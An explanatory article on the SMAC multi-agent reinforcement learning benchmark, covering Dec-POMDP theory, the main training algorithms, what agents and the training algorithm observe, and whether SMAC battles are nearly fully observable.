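# The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC): what it tests and why it is nearly fully observable

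## What problem was SMAC built to measure?

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a benchmark for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to earn a reward together. It consists of small battles in the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning program, or agent, controls each soldier on one side and sees only the area around that soldier. The game's built-in script controls the other side. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) offered these battles in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* as a shared test of how well a team can learn to cooperate when no member sees everything.

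SMAC became one of the field's most popular tests, and doubts followed. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) gives SMAC as an example of a task that is "nearly fully observable". If so, its battles may measure little of how partial views affect a team. Judging that description requires some theory, which a game much smaller than StarCraft is enough to introduce.

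### Two agents and a tiger

The game is Dec-Tiger, a standard toy problem. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure, and neither agent knows which is which. At each step an agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. Listening carries a small penalty and produces a growl that seems to come from the left or the right, sometimes from the wrong side. The agents cannot talk, and neither knows what the other has heard. The team does best if both open the treasure door together and receives a large penalty if either opens the tiger's door.

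Researchers model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The model has these parts:

- a number of agents, $n$ (two in Dec-Tiger);
- a set of states, where a state $s$ is the full description of the world at one moment (tiger on the left, or tiger on the right);
- a set of actions for each agent, which combine into a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
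- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$;
- one reward function $r(s, \mathbf{a})$, which pays the same number to the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, with a rule for how likely each one is;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

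The team tries to maximise the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. At each step, an agent has only its local observation and what it remembers. Its history is the sequence of its own past observations and actions, and the joint history combines the histories of all the agents. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in a Dec-POMDP an agent's policy can depend only on its own history.

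An agent needs the whole history because a single growl can mislead it. Suppose each agent hears a growl from the tiger's true side 85% of the time, and the two agents' errors are independent. After one growl from the left, an agent should be 85% confident that the tiger is there. After two in a row it should be 97% confident, and after three, more than 99%. An agent that remembers only the latest growl never gets past 85%, however long it listens.

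An agent must also consider what its teammate has heard. After two growls from the left, it is 97% sure where the tiger is, but only about 70% sure that its teammate heard the same thing. There is roughly a 25% chance that the teammate heard one growl from each side and is back at even odds, and a 4% chance that it heard two from the right and is confident of the wrong answer. Whether to open a door now depends on which of these is true, and the teammate is equally uncertain about what the agent heard. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes the resulting regress, in which agents need beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on without end. A lone agent avoids this because a single probability distribution over states summarises everything useful in its history, but teams have no such general summary. *A Unified Approach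 to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) adds that an agent's beliefs depend on the strategies everyone has followed so far, so it needs some idea of how its teammates choose in order to interpret events properly.

The number of possible policies grows accordingly. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) gives a formula for counting them. With three actions, two possible sounds and four steps, a Dec-Tiger agent has 15 possible histories to plan for and $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, policies that involve no randomness. The pair has about 200 trillion, compared with 81 if both agents could see the tiger.

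Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete, a result that dates from the early 2000s. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the result describes the hardest cases in a very large class. As Bernstein and colleagues also note, that class includes the ordinary Markov decision process, in which one agent sees the whole state. A task can therefore be a Dec-POMDP even when its hidden information hardly matters, so calling SMAC a Dec-POMDP doesn't show that it is hard or that its hidden information matters.

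### Learning a policy by trial

The usual approach to a StarCraft battle is to represent each policy as a neural network and improve it through practice, rather than to list the possible policies. Two quantities guide the improvement. The value of a history, $V(h)$, is the discounted reward the team can expect from that point on if everyone keeps to the current policies. The action value, $Q(h, a)$, is the same expectation after action $a$.

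Policy-gradient methods let the team play, record the discounted reward $G$ that followed each action, and then adjust the network's weights $\psi$, in essence by

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha \, G \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h),$$

where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ after history $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The term $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)$ is the direction in weight space that makes $a$ more likely. Actions that preceded large rewards therefore get a bigger push.

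In Dec-Tiger, the same decision after the same history may lead to treasure in one episode and to the tiger in the next, because a growl was misleading or the teammate did something odd. An update from a handful of episodes is therefore only a noisy estimate of the true gradient. Its variance is how much it scatters from one batch of episodes to another, and its bias is the gap between its average and the true gradient. The distinction matters for SMAC because training on more episodes averages out variance but does not reduce bias.

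One remedy for variance costs nothing in bias. The algorithm subtracts from $G$ a baseline $b$, a number that may depend on the situation but not on the agent's chosen action. Its average effect on the gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A good baseline is an estimate of the value itself, so that the update responds to whether things went better or worse than expected. A learned estimate of the value is called a critic, and the policy it helps to train is the actor. Actor-critic methods also use the critic to replace most of $G$. After one step with reward $r$, which takes the agent from history $h$ to $h'$, the update uses $r + \gamma V(h') - V(h)$, which is the reward just received plus the critic's discounted estimate of what is still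 to come, minus its estimate before the step. This has much lower variance than a whole episode's reward, but it can bias the gradient if the critic is systematically wrong.

Designers can choose what information the critic receives. A history-based critic receives one agent's history or the joint history, a state-based critic receives the true state without any history, and a history-state critic receives both. Later researchers objected to state-based critics. Amato calls them unsound in general for partially observable tasks, but says they can work well where agents see nearly everything.

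The actor's memory is a separate choice. A reactive policy uses only the latest observation. A recurrent policy is a neural network that carries a learned memory from step to step, so in principle it can use the whole history. The Dec-Tiger agent that never gets past 85% is reactive. Amato (2026) warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones with memory, but says they do well when the task "is not really partially observable" or when past observations don't help with the decision. A high score for a reactive policy is evidence that memory wasn't needed, but it doesn't show which of these two reasons applies.

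### What the training program may know

Training usually happens in a simulator, which contains a full description of the environment called the global state. In Dec-Tiger this includes the tiger's location, and in StarCraft it includes every soldier's position. Under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the learning algorithm can use the global state and every agent's information during training, but each agent then acts only on its own history. In Amato's account, the idea goes back through planning research to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s, and it has never had a formal definition.

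Four algorithms come up again and again in work on SMAC, and they differ in where the global state enters.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, an actor-critic method in which each actor uses only its own history. A single critic receives the global state, the actions of the whole team and the current observation of the agent it is evaluating. It compares the action that agent took with the average over the agent's alternatives, while holding its teammates' actions fixed.

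Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) introduced QMIX, a method with no separate actor. Each agent learns action values from its own history and picks the action with the highest value. During training, a mixing network combines these values into one estimate for the team, using weights that depend on the global state. The weights are never negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, and each agent's highest-valued action is also its part of the highest-valued joint action. The mixing network is not needed after training.

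MAPPO is a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for teams of agents. PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move the policy. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), Yu, Velu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic global information only to reduce variance. On SMAC, their main versions combine the global state with the agent's own local observation, because the state alone omits details such as which actions the agent has available.

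Unlike the other methods, IPPO (independent PPO) does not use the global state at all. In the version that Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, each agent's critic uses that agent's recent local observations, and the only centralised element is that all agents share the same network weights. This makes IPPO a natural control for measuring what the global state contributes.

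### The gap in 2019

COMA and QMIX are older than SMAC, and each came with its own StarCraft experiments. The COMA experiments used the original StarCraft in a deliberately harder form. Earlier work had mostly used one controller with a view of the whole map, but Foerster and colleagues cut each unit's field of view to the firing range of its weapons to introduce "significant partial observability". They also tested a simple hand-written script that runs the soldiers forward and concentrates fire on one enemy at a time. In battles between two groups of five marines, the script won 98% with a full view and 66% with the restricted view. With three marines a side, its win rate fell from 74% to 35%, but in a mixed battle of dragoons and zealots it fell only from 68% to 63%.

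The scores don't show how much of these drops came from limited sight, because the same restriction removed a built-in command that walks a unit into range before it fires. The restriction also left agents unable to tell a dead enemy from a distant one, so they wasted turns on impossible attacks.

Comparing results between papers was harder still, because each group designed its own tests. Foerster and colleagues could not compare their results with those of the study they considered closest to their own setting, because it had not reported absolute win rates. They instead used published results for centralised controllers that had a full view and the easier commands. The QMIX paper then switched to StarCraft II and used new battles.

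Samvelyan and colleagues argued that standard environments, such as the Atari games of the Arcade Learning Environment and the MuJoCo physics simulator, had helped single-agent research progress rapidly, but that cooperative multi-agent research had nothing comparable. Most papers relied on "one-off toy problems", which could be too simple or favor the algorithm being proposed. The alternatives had other flaws. In simulated soccer games, for instance, most agents needed to coordinate very little. They chose cooperative tasks for SMAC partly because these are easier to score, since researchers don't have to decide which learning opponent to test against. They chose partial observability because most real systems, such as groups of drones or self-driving cars, depend on limited or noisy sensors.

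SMAC provided 14 battle scenarios, open-source code for the main algorithms and a common set of rules. Researchers were to keep the maps, the observations and the strength of the enemy script unchanged, run each experiment several times (the SMAC paper used five runs) and report the median share of battles won. The algorithm could use the global state in training, but at test time each agent had to act only on its own history.

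*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* presents its scenarios as a test of whether algorithms can handle partial observability and high-dimensional inputs, and whether teammates can learn to work together when each must act alone. It also lists other difficulties: teammates change as they learn, which makes each agent's environment unstable; a single team reward does not show which agents earned it; and the number of joint actions makes their value hard to represent. Only partial observability concerns what the agents cannot see. The score is a single win rate, however, and a low one could come from any of these difficulties.

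The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (2019) includes some evidence about what makes its scenarios hard. It tested a script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy and ignores the limits on sight. The script still performed relatively poorly, which the paper takes as a sign that the battles demand more than concentrated fire. The result also suggests that seeing more is not enough to win. For the five hardest scenarios, where every algorithm did badly, the paper suggests that the bottleneck was exploration, meaning that the agents did not find good tactics often enough to learn from them.

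They also tested whether agents needed memory by training QMIX with and without a recurrent network on two scenarios. Memory was unnecessary in a symmetric battle with three Stalkers (ranged walkers) and five Zealots (close-combat warriors) on each side, but crucial when three Stalkers alone faced five Zealots. To win the second scenario, the Stalkers must keep retreating and firing for most of the battle, a technique that players call kiting. The result in this scenario is evidence that histories can matter in SMAC, though it doesn't show what the agents needed to remember. It could be an enemy that has moved out of sight, or equally something about the agent itself, such as how recently it fired its weapon, which the global state includes and the local observation does not.

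## What do the agents see in a SMAC battle, and what does the training algorithm see?

SMAC gives the training algorithm several facts that it doesn't give the agents, such as how recently a unit fired its weapon. Amato calls SMAC "nearly fully observable", which implies that these facts matter little. To judge whether that is right, we need to know exactly how the battles work and what information the agents and the algorithm each receive.

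### Fourteen battles

In the full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and raise armies. SMAC keeps only micromanagement, or micro, which is the control of individual units in a fight. The 14 battles that Samvelyan and colleagues published differ in the units on each side, their starting positions and the terrain.

| Battle | Agents' team | Enemy team | Kind | Difficulty label (2019) |
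|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | symmetric | easy |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | symmetric | easy |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | symmetric | easy |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | asymmetric | easy |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | asymmetric | hard |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | asymmetric | super hard |
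| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | asymmetric | super hard |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | asymmetric | super hard |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | micro-trick | easy |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | micro-trick | hard |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | micro-trick | hard |
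| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | micro-trick | hard |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | micro-trick | super hard |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | micro-trick | super hard |

The difficulty labels record how well the algorithms of 2019 did, so they are partly a fact about those algorithms.

In a symmetric battle the armies are identical, and the agents have to discover which unit types are especially effective against others and protect the teammates at risk. In an asymmetric battle the enemy has more units, so the agents have to fight more efficiently, partly by paying attention to each enemy's remaining health. A micro-trick battle calls for a particular manoeuvre. In corridor, for instance, six Zealots should block a narrow passage so that the 24 Zerglings, small and fast close-combat creatures, cannot attack from several directions at once. In 2s_vs_1sc, two Stalkers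 face a Spine Crawler, a stationary defensive structure, and should take turns drawing its fire so that their shields have time to recover.

Two skills matter in nearly every battle. Focus fire means shooting one enemy at a time, and avoiding overkill means not firing more shots at an enemy than it takes to kill it. A Marine, the game's basic rifle infantry, has 45 health, and a shot from another Marine removes 6, so a kill takes eight shots. If five Marines each pick a different target, then after seven volleys every target has 3 health left and all five enemies are still shooting. The same 35 shots, perfectly concentrated, would have killed four enemies. But if all five Marines fire at the same target, they use ten shots in two volleys where eight were enough. To avoid this, two of them should switch targets on the second volley, but each has to choose without knowing what the others are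 choosing at that moment.

The enemy script runs at level 7, which the game labels "very difficult". When an episode starts, it sends its units to attack the agents, so the agents rarely need to look for the enemy. In the normal game, an idle unit that is attacked shoots back automatically. SMAC disables this for the agents' units, which stand still until an agent gives them an order, but keeps it for enemy units. Every episode of a given battle begins with the same armies in the same places at full health, though SMACv2, the 2022 revision, changed this.

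### Winning, and the reward for trying

An episode ends when one army is dead or when time runs out, which counts as a defeat. *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the time limits for eight battles, from 70 timesteps in 5m_vs_6m to 400 in corridor. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which rebuilds SMAC without the StarCraft II game, gives each timestep half a second of game time. At that rate, 5m_vs_6m lasts at most 35 seconds.

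Samvelyan and colleagues measured the win rate by pausing training every 10,000 timesteps and running 32 test battles, in which each agent took its highest-rated action with no random exploration. One battle therefore changes the result of a single test by about three percentage points. According to *SMAC*, the public code repository of WhiRL, the Oxford group behind the benchmark, results from different versions of StarCraft II are not always comparable.

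Winning happens only at the end of a battle, and early in training it may never happen at all, so by default the agents learn from a more generous signal, a shaped reward. In each timestep the whole team receives

$$r_t = \frac{20}{D}\left(d_t + 10\,k_t + 200\,w_t\right),$$

where $d_t$ is the health and shields that enemy units lost in that timestep, $k_t$ is the number of enemies killed, and $w_t$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. The constant $D$ is the total of everything available: all the enemies' health and shields, 10 for each enemy and 200 for the win. This puts the maximum at about 20 in every battle.

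In 5m_vs_6m, $D$ is $6 \times 45 + 6 \times 10 + 200 = 530$. Damage is worth up to 10.2 points in total, kills 2.3 and victory 7.5. A team that loses every battle after killing five of the six enemies and never hitting the sixth averages 10.4 points, a little over half the maximum, with a win rate of zero. Average reward is therefore a poor substitute for win rate. The default reward also has no penalty for losing a teammate. Michalski and colleagues point out that the total can exceed 20, because some units have shields that regenerate and agents are rewarded again for shooting away the same shield.

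SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward during the battle. This matches the goal of winning exactly but gives the agents far less to learn from. Samvelyan and colleagues encourage researchers to use the shaped reward so that their results are comparable.

### What one agent observes

Each agent's local observation is a list of numbers rather than an image. It describes the units inside a circle of radius 9, the sight range, around the agent's own unit. The radius is the same for every unit type, regardless of that unit's sight range in the ordinary game. Most of the maps that SMAClite recreates measure 32 by 32, so the circle covers at most about a quarter of such a map. Michalski and colleagues describe no limit on sight other than distance, so a wall between two units does not hide them from each other.

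The observation in its default form has four parts, which Michalski and colleagues set out in order:

- Movement: four numbers, one for each of north, south, east and west, that show whether the unit can move that way.
- Enemies: for each enemy in sight, whether the agent can attack it now, its distance, its relative position (x and y offsets from the agent's own unit), its health, its shields and its type.
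- Teammates: for each teammate in sight, a 1 that marks it as visible, then the same distance, offsets, health, shields and type.
- The agent's own unit: its health, shields and type.

Shields appear only if the army has them, and unit type appears only if an army contains more than one type. SMAC divides each number by its maximum, so a Marine with 27 of its 45 health has a health value of 0.6, and an enemy 4.5 units away has a distance value of 0.5.

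The 2019 paper also describes two features that its own experiments left out. One is the last action of each visible teammate. The other is the terrain at eight points around the unit, including the height of each point and whether a unit can walk there. Studies that switch these on give their agents more information than the default does, so two papers can both report "SMAC" results for agents that observe different things.

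Each unit has a fixed place in the list. Enemy 3 occupies the same positions in the list for every agent at every timestep, and the action for attacking it always has the same number. This fixed order lets agents focus their fire without communicating if they all learn a rule such as "shoot the lowest-numbered enemy in range" and have roughly the same enemies in range.

A unit's block of numbers is all zeros when the unit is out of sight or dead. So, as Samvelyan and colleagues say, an agent cannot tell distant teammates or enemies from dead ones. Memory helps a little. An agent that saw a nearby teammate with very little health, and then saw zeros, can reasonably conclude that the teammate died. A teammate that was healthy and walking away near the edge of the agent's sight range is probably still alive.

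An agent's observation also leaves out its own unit's position on the map, since all positions are relative to that unit. It leaves out the unit's weapon cooldown too, which is the time left before it can fire again. An agent with memory can estimate both from its past actions, but a reactive policy cannot.

### What the global state adds

The global state is a single list for the whole battle, with no sight limit. In Michalski and colleagues' account it contains:

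- for every unit on the agents' team: health, cooldown, position relative to the centre of the map, and shields and type where they apply;
- for every enemy: health, position, and shields and type where they apply;
- for every agent: its last action.

Medivacs, the flying healers in MMM2, do not shoot, so instead of a weapon cooldown the state includes the energy they use to heal.

Compared with a single agent's observation, the global state adds every unit outside that agent's sight range, the cooldown or energy of the whole team, positions on a common map, and every agent's last action. It also shows which units are dead. It adds much less to the agents' combined observations: the cooldowns and energy, the last actions, the common map, and any enemy that no agent can see.

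SMAC's "global state" is slightly less complete than a Dec-POMDP's state, which is enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. For example, it omits the enemies' cooldowns, which affect who takes damage in the next half-second. It also omits the terrain, whereas each agent's observation at least includes the directions in which its unit can move.

The sizes of both lists follow from the number of units. Using the feature counts in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an all-Marine battle with $n$ agents and $m$ enemies gives each agent

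$$4 + 5m + 5(n-1) + 1$$

numbers, and gives the training algorithm

$$4n + 3m + n(6+m).$$

The final term records the agents' last actions, using $6+m$ numbers for each agent, and makes up most of the state in large battles. In 27m_vs_30m, an agent observes 285 numbers and the global state holds 1,170, of which 972 record the last actions.

### Actions, and what the mask gives away

An agent picks one action in each timestep. The documentation of DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, numbers the actions as follows: 0 is no-op (do nothing), 1 is stop, 2 to 5 are moves north, south, east and west, and each number from 6 upwards is an attack on one particular enemy. The number of actions is therefore six plus the number of enemies, and ranges from 7 in 2s_vs_1sc to 70 in 2c_vs_64zg. Medivacs have "heal" actions aimed at teammates instead of attacks.

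Agents can attack only enemies within 6 units, the shooting range. Samvelyan and colleagues made this smaller than the sight range so that agents see an enemy before they can attack it and have to move into position. In the older StarCraft experiments with COMA, agents could see no farther than they could shoot. The 6-unit limit applies to every unit type, including those that fight hand to hand, so a Zealot ordered to attack an enemy 5 units away must first walk to it. As in the COMA experiments, the limit also keeps agents from using the built-in walk-and-attack command on distant enemies.

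SMAC gives each agent a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks the currently available actions, and stops with an error if the agent chooses any other action. Dead units can only take no-op, which living units can never take. A move is available if the way is clear, and an attack is available if the target is alive and within a distance of 6, even if the weapon has not recharged.

Each agent has the mask while it acts, so the mask is part of what the agent sees, although researchers usually describe only the observation. This changes little with the default observation, whose movement and "can attack" entries already hold the same facts. It would matter if someone blanked out the observation to test whether agents need it. From the mask alone, an agent could still tell that it was alive, which directions were open and which enemies were within 6 units. Because the enemies' numbering is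 fixed, that is enough to carry out "shoot the lowest-numbered enemy in range".

### One timestep of 5m_vs_6m

In 5m_vs_6m, the agents control five Marines against six. Each agent has 12 actions: no-op, stop, four moves and six attacks. The five agents therefore have $12^5 = 248{,}832$ joint actions per timestep. By the formulas above, each agent observes $4 + 30 + 20 + 1 = 55$ numbers and the global state holds $20 + 18 + 60 = 98$. *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the same state size and number of actions for this battle.

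The table shows an invented moment from the middle of a fight on open ground and follows the view of one agent, Marine 1. Positions are in map units from the centre, with x running east and y running north. In Marine 1's observation, distances and offsets are fractions of the sight range. Health is a fraction of 45 throughout.

| Unit | In Marine 1's observation | In the global state |
|---|---|---|
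| Marine 1 | health 0.60 | health 0.60, weapon ready, at (−4, 0) |
| Marine 2 | visible, distance 0.22, offset (0, 0.22), health 1.00 | health 1.00, weapon recharging, at (−4, 2) |
| Marine 3 | visible, distance 0.22, offset (0, −0.22), health 0.73 | health 0.73, weapon ready, at (−4, −2) |
| Marine 4 | five zeros | dead |
| Marine 5 | five zeros | health 1.00, weapon ready, at (−12, −6) |
| Enemy 1 | can attack, distance 0.57, offset (0.56, 0.11), health 0.20 | health 0.20, at (1, 1) |
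| Enemy 2 | can attack, distance 0.60, offset (0.56, −0.22), health 1.00 | health 1.00, at (1, −2) |
| Enemy 3 | cannot attack, distance 0.78, offset (0.78, 0), health 1.00 | health 1.00, at (3, 0) |
| Enemy 4 | cannot attack, distance 0.85, offset (0.78, 0.33), health 1.00 | health 1.00, at (3, 3) |
| Enemy 5 | five zeros | health 0.47, at (6, 1) |
| Enemy 6 | five zeros | dead |

Marine 1's observation also has four ones for the directions it can move in. The global state has 60 numbers for the agents' last actions, five of them ones and the rest zeros.

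Marine 1 sees identical blocks for Marine 4, which is dead, and Marine 5, which is alive and 10 units away. Marine 3 is 8.9 units from Marine 5 and can see it, but cannot pass this on to Marine 1. Enemy 5 is just over 10 units from the nearest living Marine, so no one on the team can see it, and only the training algorithm has its position.

The mask leaves Marine 1 with seven of its 12 actions: stop, four moves and attacks on enemies 1 and 2. Marine 2 has six, because only enemy 1 is in its range. Marine 3 has seven, Marine 5 has five and Marine 4 has one. That makes $7 \times 6 \times 7 \times 5 \times 1 = 1{,}470$ legal joint actions, about 0.6% of the 248,832 there would be without the mask.

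Enemy 1 has 9 health left, so two shots will kill it. Marine 1 can work out from the positions that Marines 2 and 3 both have enemy 1 in range. Marine 2's weapon is recharging, but that information is in the global state and not in Marine 1's observation. If Marine 1 expects both of the others to shoot enemy 1, it should fire at enemy 2 to avoid wasting a shot. Enemy 1 then survives with 3 health and keeps firing, and the team gets a reward of 0.45 for 12 points of damage. If Marines 1 and 3 both shoot enemy 1 instead, it dies and the team gets 0.72. Marine 1 may be able to guess from memory that Marine 2 is recharging, for instance if an enemy's health just dropped in a way that only a shot from Marine 2 explains. Experiments are needed to show how often gaps like this decide a battle.

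Not every study gives its training algorithm the information in the right-hand column. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a version of SMAC that builds the state by concatenating the agents' observations, on the grounds that many environments provide no separate state. In the moment above, that state would still show Marine 5 as alive, because its own observation and Marine 3's include that fact. But neither the training algorithm nor the agents would have information about enemy 5 or the state of Marine 2's weapon.

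## In what sense is SMAC nearly fully observable?

Agents in SMAC do not see everything. In the 5m_vs_6m example above, Marine 1 had no information about a living teammate 10 units away or about an enemy that no one on its team could see. Researchers describe the benchmark's observability in opposite ways. Amato calls it nearly fully observable, while *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) gives its agents a memory because of SMAC's "severe partial observability".

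Some of this disagreement is about words, because "partially observable" can mean several things. It may mean only that agents lack some of the information in the global state, which is true of SMAC. It may also mean that the missing information would change an agent's best action, so that a team without it loses battles it could have won. Or it may mean that an agent needs something that only a teammate has seen. A lone robot in a dark maze lacks information it needs, but has no teammate who could supply it. In the sense that matters for a test of cooperation, SMAC is nearly fully observable if its agents rarely lack information that would change their best action and, when they do, their teammates rarely have it.

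### What one agent would need from another

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) named the cooperative version of the idea "meaningful partial observability". By their definition, one agent must observe something that is relevant to another agent's choice of action, now or later, and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observation.

Dec-Tiger meets all of these conditions because the growl one agent hears is relevant to whether its teammate should open a door, and the teammate can only guess what that agent heard.

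The conditions exclude information that an agent doesn't need from its teammates, either because it has no bearing on the agent's actions or because the agent can infer it. They also exclude information that no agent observes, since the team can't use it however well its members cooperate. Ellis and colleagues conclude that a task without meaningful partial observability is not truly decentralised, because every agent can ignore or work out whatever it lacks. They consider meaningful partial observability essential to the worst-case hardness that Bernstein and colleagues proved for Dec-POMDPs.

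Marine 1's observation in 5m_vs_6m left out several facts, and they do differently against this definition:

- Enemy 5 was alive and just over 10 units from the nearest Marine. No agent could see it, so no agent could have told Marine 1 about it.
- Enemy 6 was dead. Marine 1 saw only zeros for it, but it could not have attacked enemy 6 in either case.
- Marine 5 was alive, which Marine 3 could see and Marine 1 could not. This probably has little bearing on Marine 1's next action, since a Marine 10 units away is too far off to help with the enemies in front of it. It might matter if Marine 1 were deciding whether to retreat.
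- Marine 2's weapon was recharging. Marine 2 could know this by remembering that it had just fired. The fact bears directly on which enemy Marine 1 should shoot, and Marine 1 can infer it only some of the time.

Marine 2's weapon can therefore meet every condition for meaningful partial observability, so SMAC does contain some. The effect is small in this case, since the wrong guess reduced the team's immediate reward by 0.27 points on a scale of about 20. Ellis and colleagues call the property "minimal" in SMAC, not absent.

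Marine 1 also doesn't know which enemy Marine 3 is about to choose. Sharing observations or seeing the whole map wouldn't solve this, because both marines choose at the same moment. SMAC could therefore be fully observable and still be a demanding test of coordination.

### Nine units of sight, six of shooting

According to Ellis and colleagues, SMAC has little meaningful partial observability because agents can always see farther than they can shoot and the two armies start close together. A team therefore does not need to communicate if each agent moves into firing range and attacks the enemies it sees.

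A short calculation shows how much the agents' views overlap. Suppose agent $A$ can shoot enemy $E$, so the distance between them is at most 6, and an ally $B$ stands within 3 units of $A$. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(B,E) \le d(B,A) + d(A,E) \le 3 + 6 = 9,$$

so $E$ is within $B$'s sight range. Any enemy that one agent can shoot is visible to every ally within 3 units of that agent. Marines 2 and 3 each stood 2 units from Marine 1, so both could see every target that Marine 1 had.

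An ally within 3 units of $A$ is guaranteed to see any enemy $A$ can shoot, and the chance falls gradually beyond that distance. If the enemy is equally likely to be anywhere in $A$'s shooting circle, an ally 6 units from $A$ sees it about 74% of the time, and an ally 9 units away sees it about 43% of the time. Allies who fight side by side are more likely to see it. If the enemy is straight ahead of $A$ at the full range of 6, an ally directly to $A$'s side can be up to $\sqrt{9^2 - 6^2} \approx 6.7$ units from $A$ and still see it.

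The margin of 3 units also helps a single agent. It sees every enemy it could shoot now, and every enemy it could shoot after moving up to 3 units closer.

The armies start close together, but not necessarily within sight of each other. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) sets two learning teams against each other on two SMAC maps, and neither team sees its opponents at the start. This matters less in the standard benchmark, where the script sends the enemy units towards the agents, so an agent that stands still will usually see them soon.

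The geometric argument is weaker when a team spreads out. In 3s_vs_5z, for instance, kiting the Zealots around the map could easily pull the Stalkers more than 9 units apart. It also covers only the positions and health of enemies. Agents cannot observe the state of a teammate's weapon at any distance.

### Fighting by the clock

Ellis and colleagues also tested how much the agents' observations matter. They trained teams with open-loop policies, which received only the timestep and the agent's identity number. For comparison, they trained closed-loop policies, which received the usual SMAC observation plus the timestep. Both kinds used the global state during training, as CTDE permits. They used MAPPO first, then QMIX on the maps that the open-loop MAPPO agents had not completely solved.

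With MAPPO, the open-loop policies, which receive no observations, were indistinguishable from the closed-loop ones on bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z. On 27m_vs_30m and on 8m_vs_9m, an extra Marine map outside the standard 14, the open-loop agents did much worse than the closed-loop ones but still won often. Open-loop QMIX did well on MMM2 and on 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop MAPPO learned nothing. Neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

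Agents can win a battle without observing it if the battle always starts the same way and has no randomness. Suppose it starts in state $s_0$, and each state and joint action lead to exactly one next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. Even for a single controller that sees the whole map, some best possible team policy makes no random choices, so it always produces the same sequence of joint actions $\mathbf{a}_0, \mathbf{a}_1, \mathbf{a}_2, \dots$. If each agent memorises its own part of this sequence and plays it back, the battle unfolds the same way and ends with the same result. Each agent then needs to know only the timestep to choose its actions, even when it can't see the whole map.

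SMAC is close to this situation at the start of a battle, since the armies always start in the same positions and SMAC adds no noise to the agents' observations. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) examined the first five timesteps of 1,000 battles on each of two SMAC maps, with the agents acting at random. The opening observations were very similar from one battle to the next and could be told apart from later ones by timestep alone. Small differences can grow as the fight goes on, so this is stronger evidence about the opening than about later timesteps.

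The open-loop result shows that SMAC has little randomness, not that its agents can see most of the battle. In a version of Dec-Tiger where the tiger is always behind the left door, the agents still cannot see it, but a policy that opens the right door at every step is perfect. Similarly, the open-loop agents would do equally well in SMAC if its sight range were zero and its battles perfectly repeatable. "Nearly fully observable" is therefore a slightly misleading description of maps like 3s5z, where agents can win without the hidden information because they can win without most of the visible information too.

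The open-loop agents could still react to events, however, because Ellis and colleagues left SMAC's action mask in place. If the network always ranks attacks first, in order of enemy ID, and moving east next, the agent walks east until it can shoot and switches targets when an enemy dies. It does this even though the network's output has not changed.

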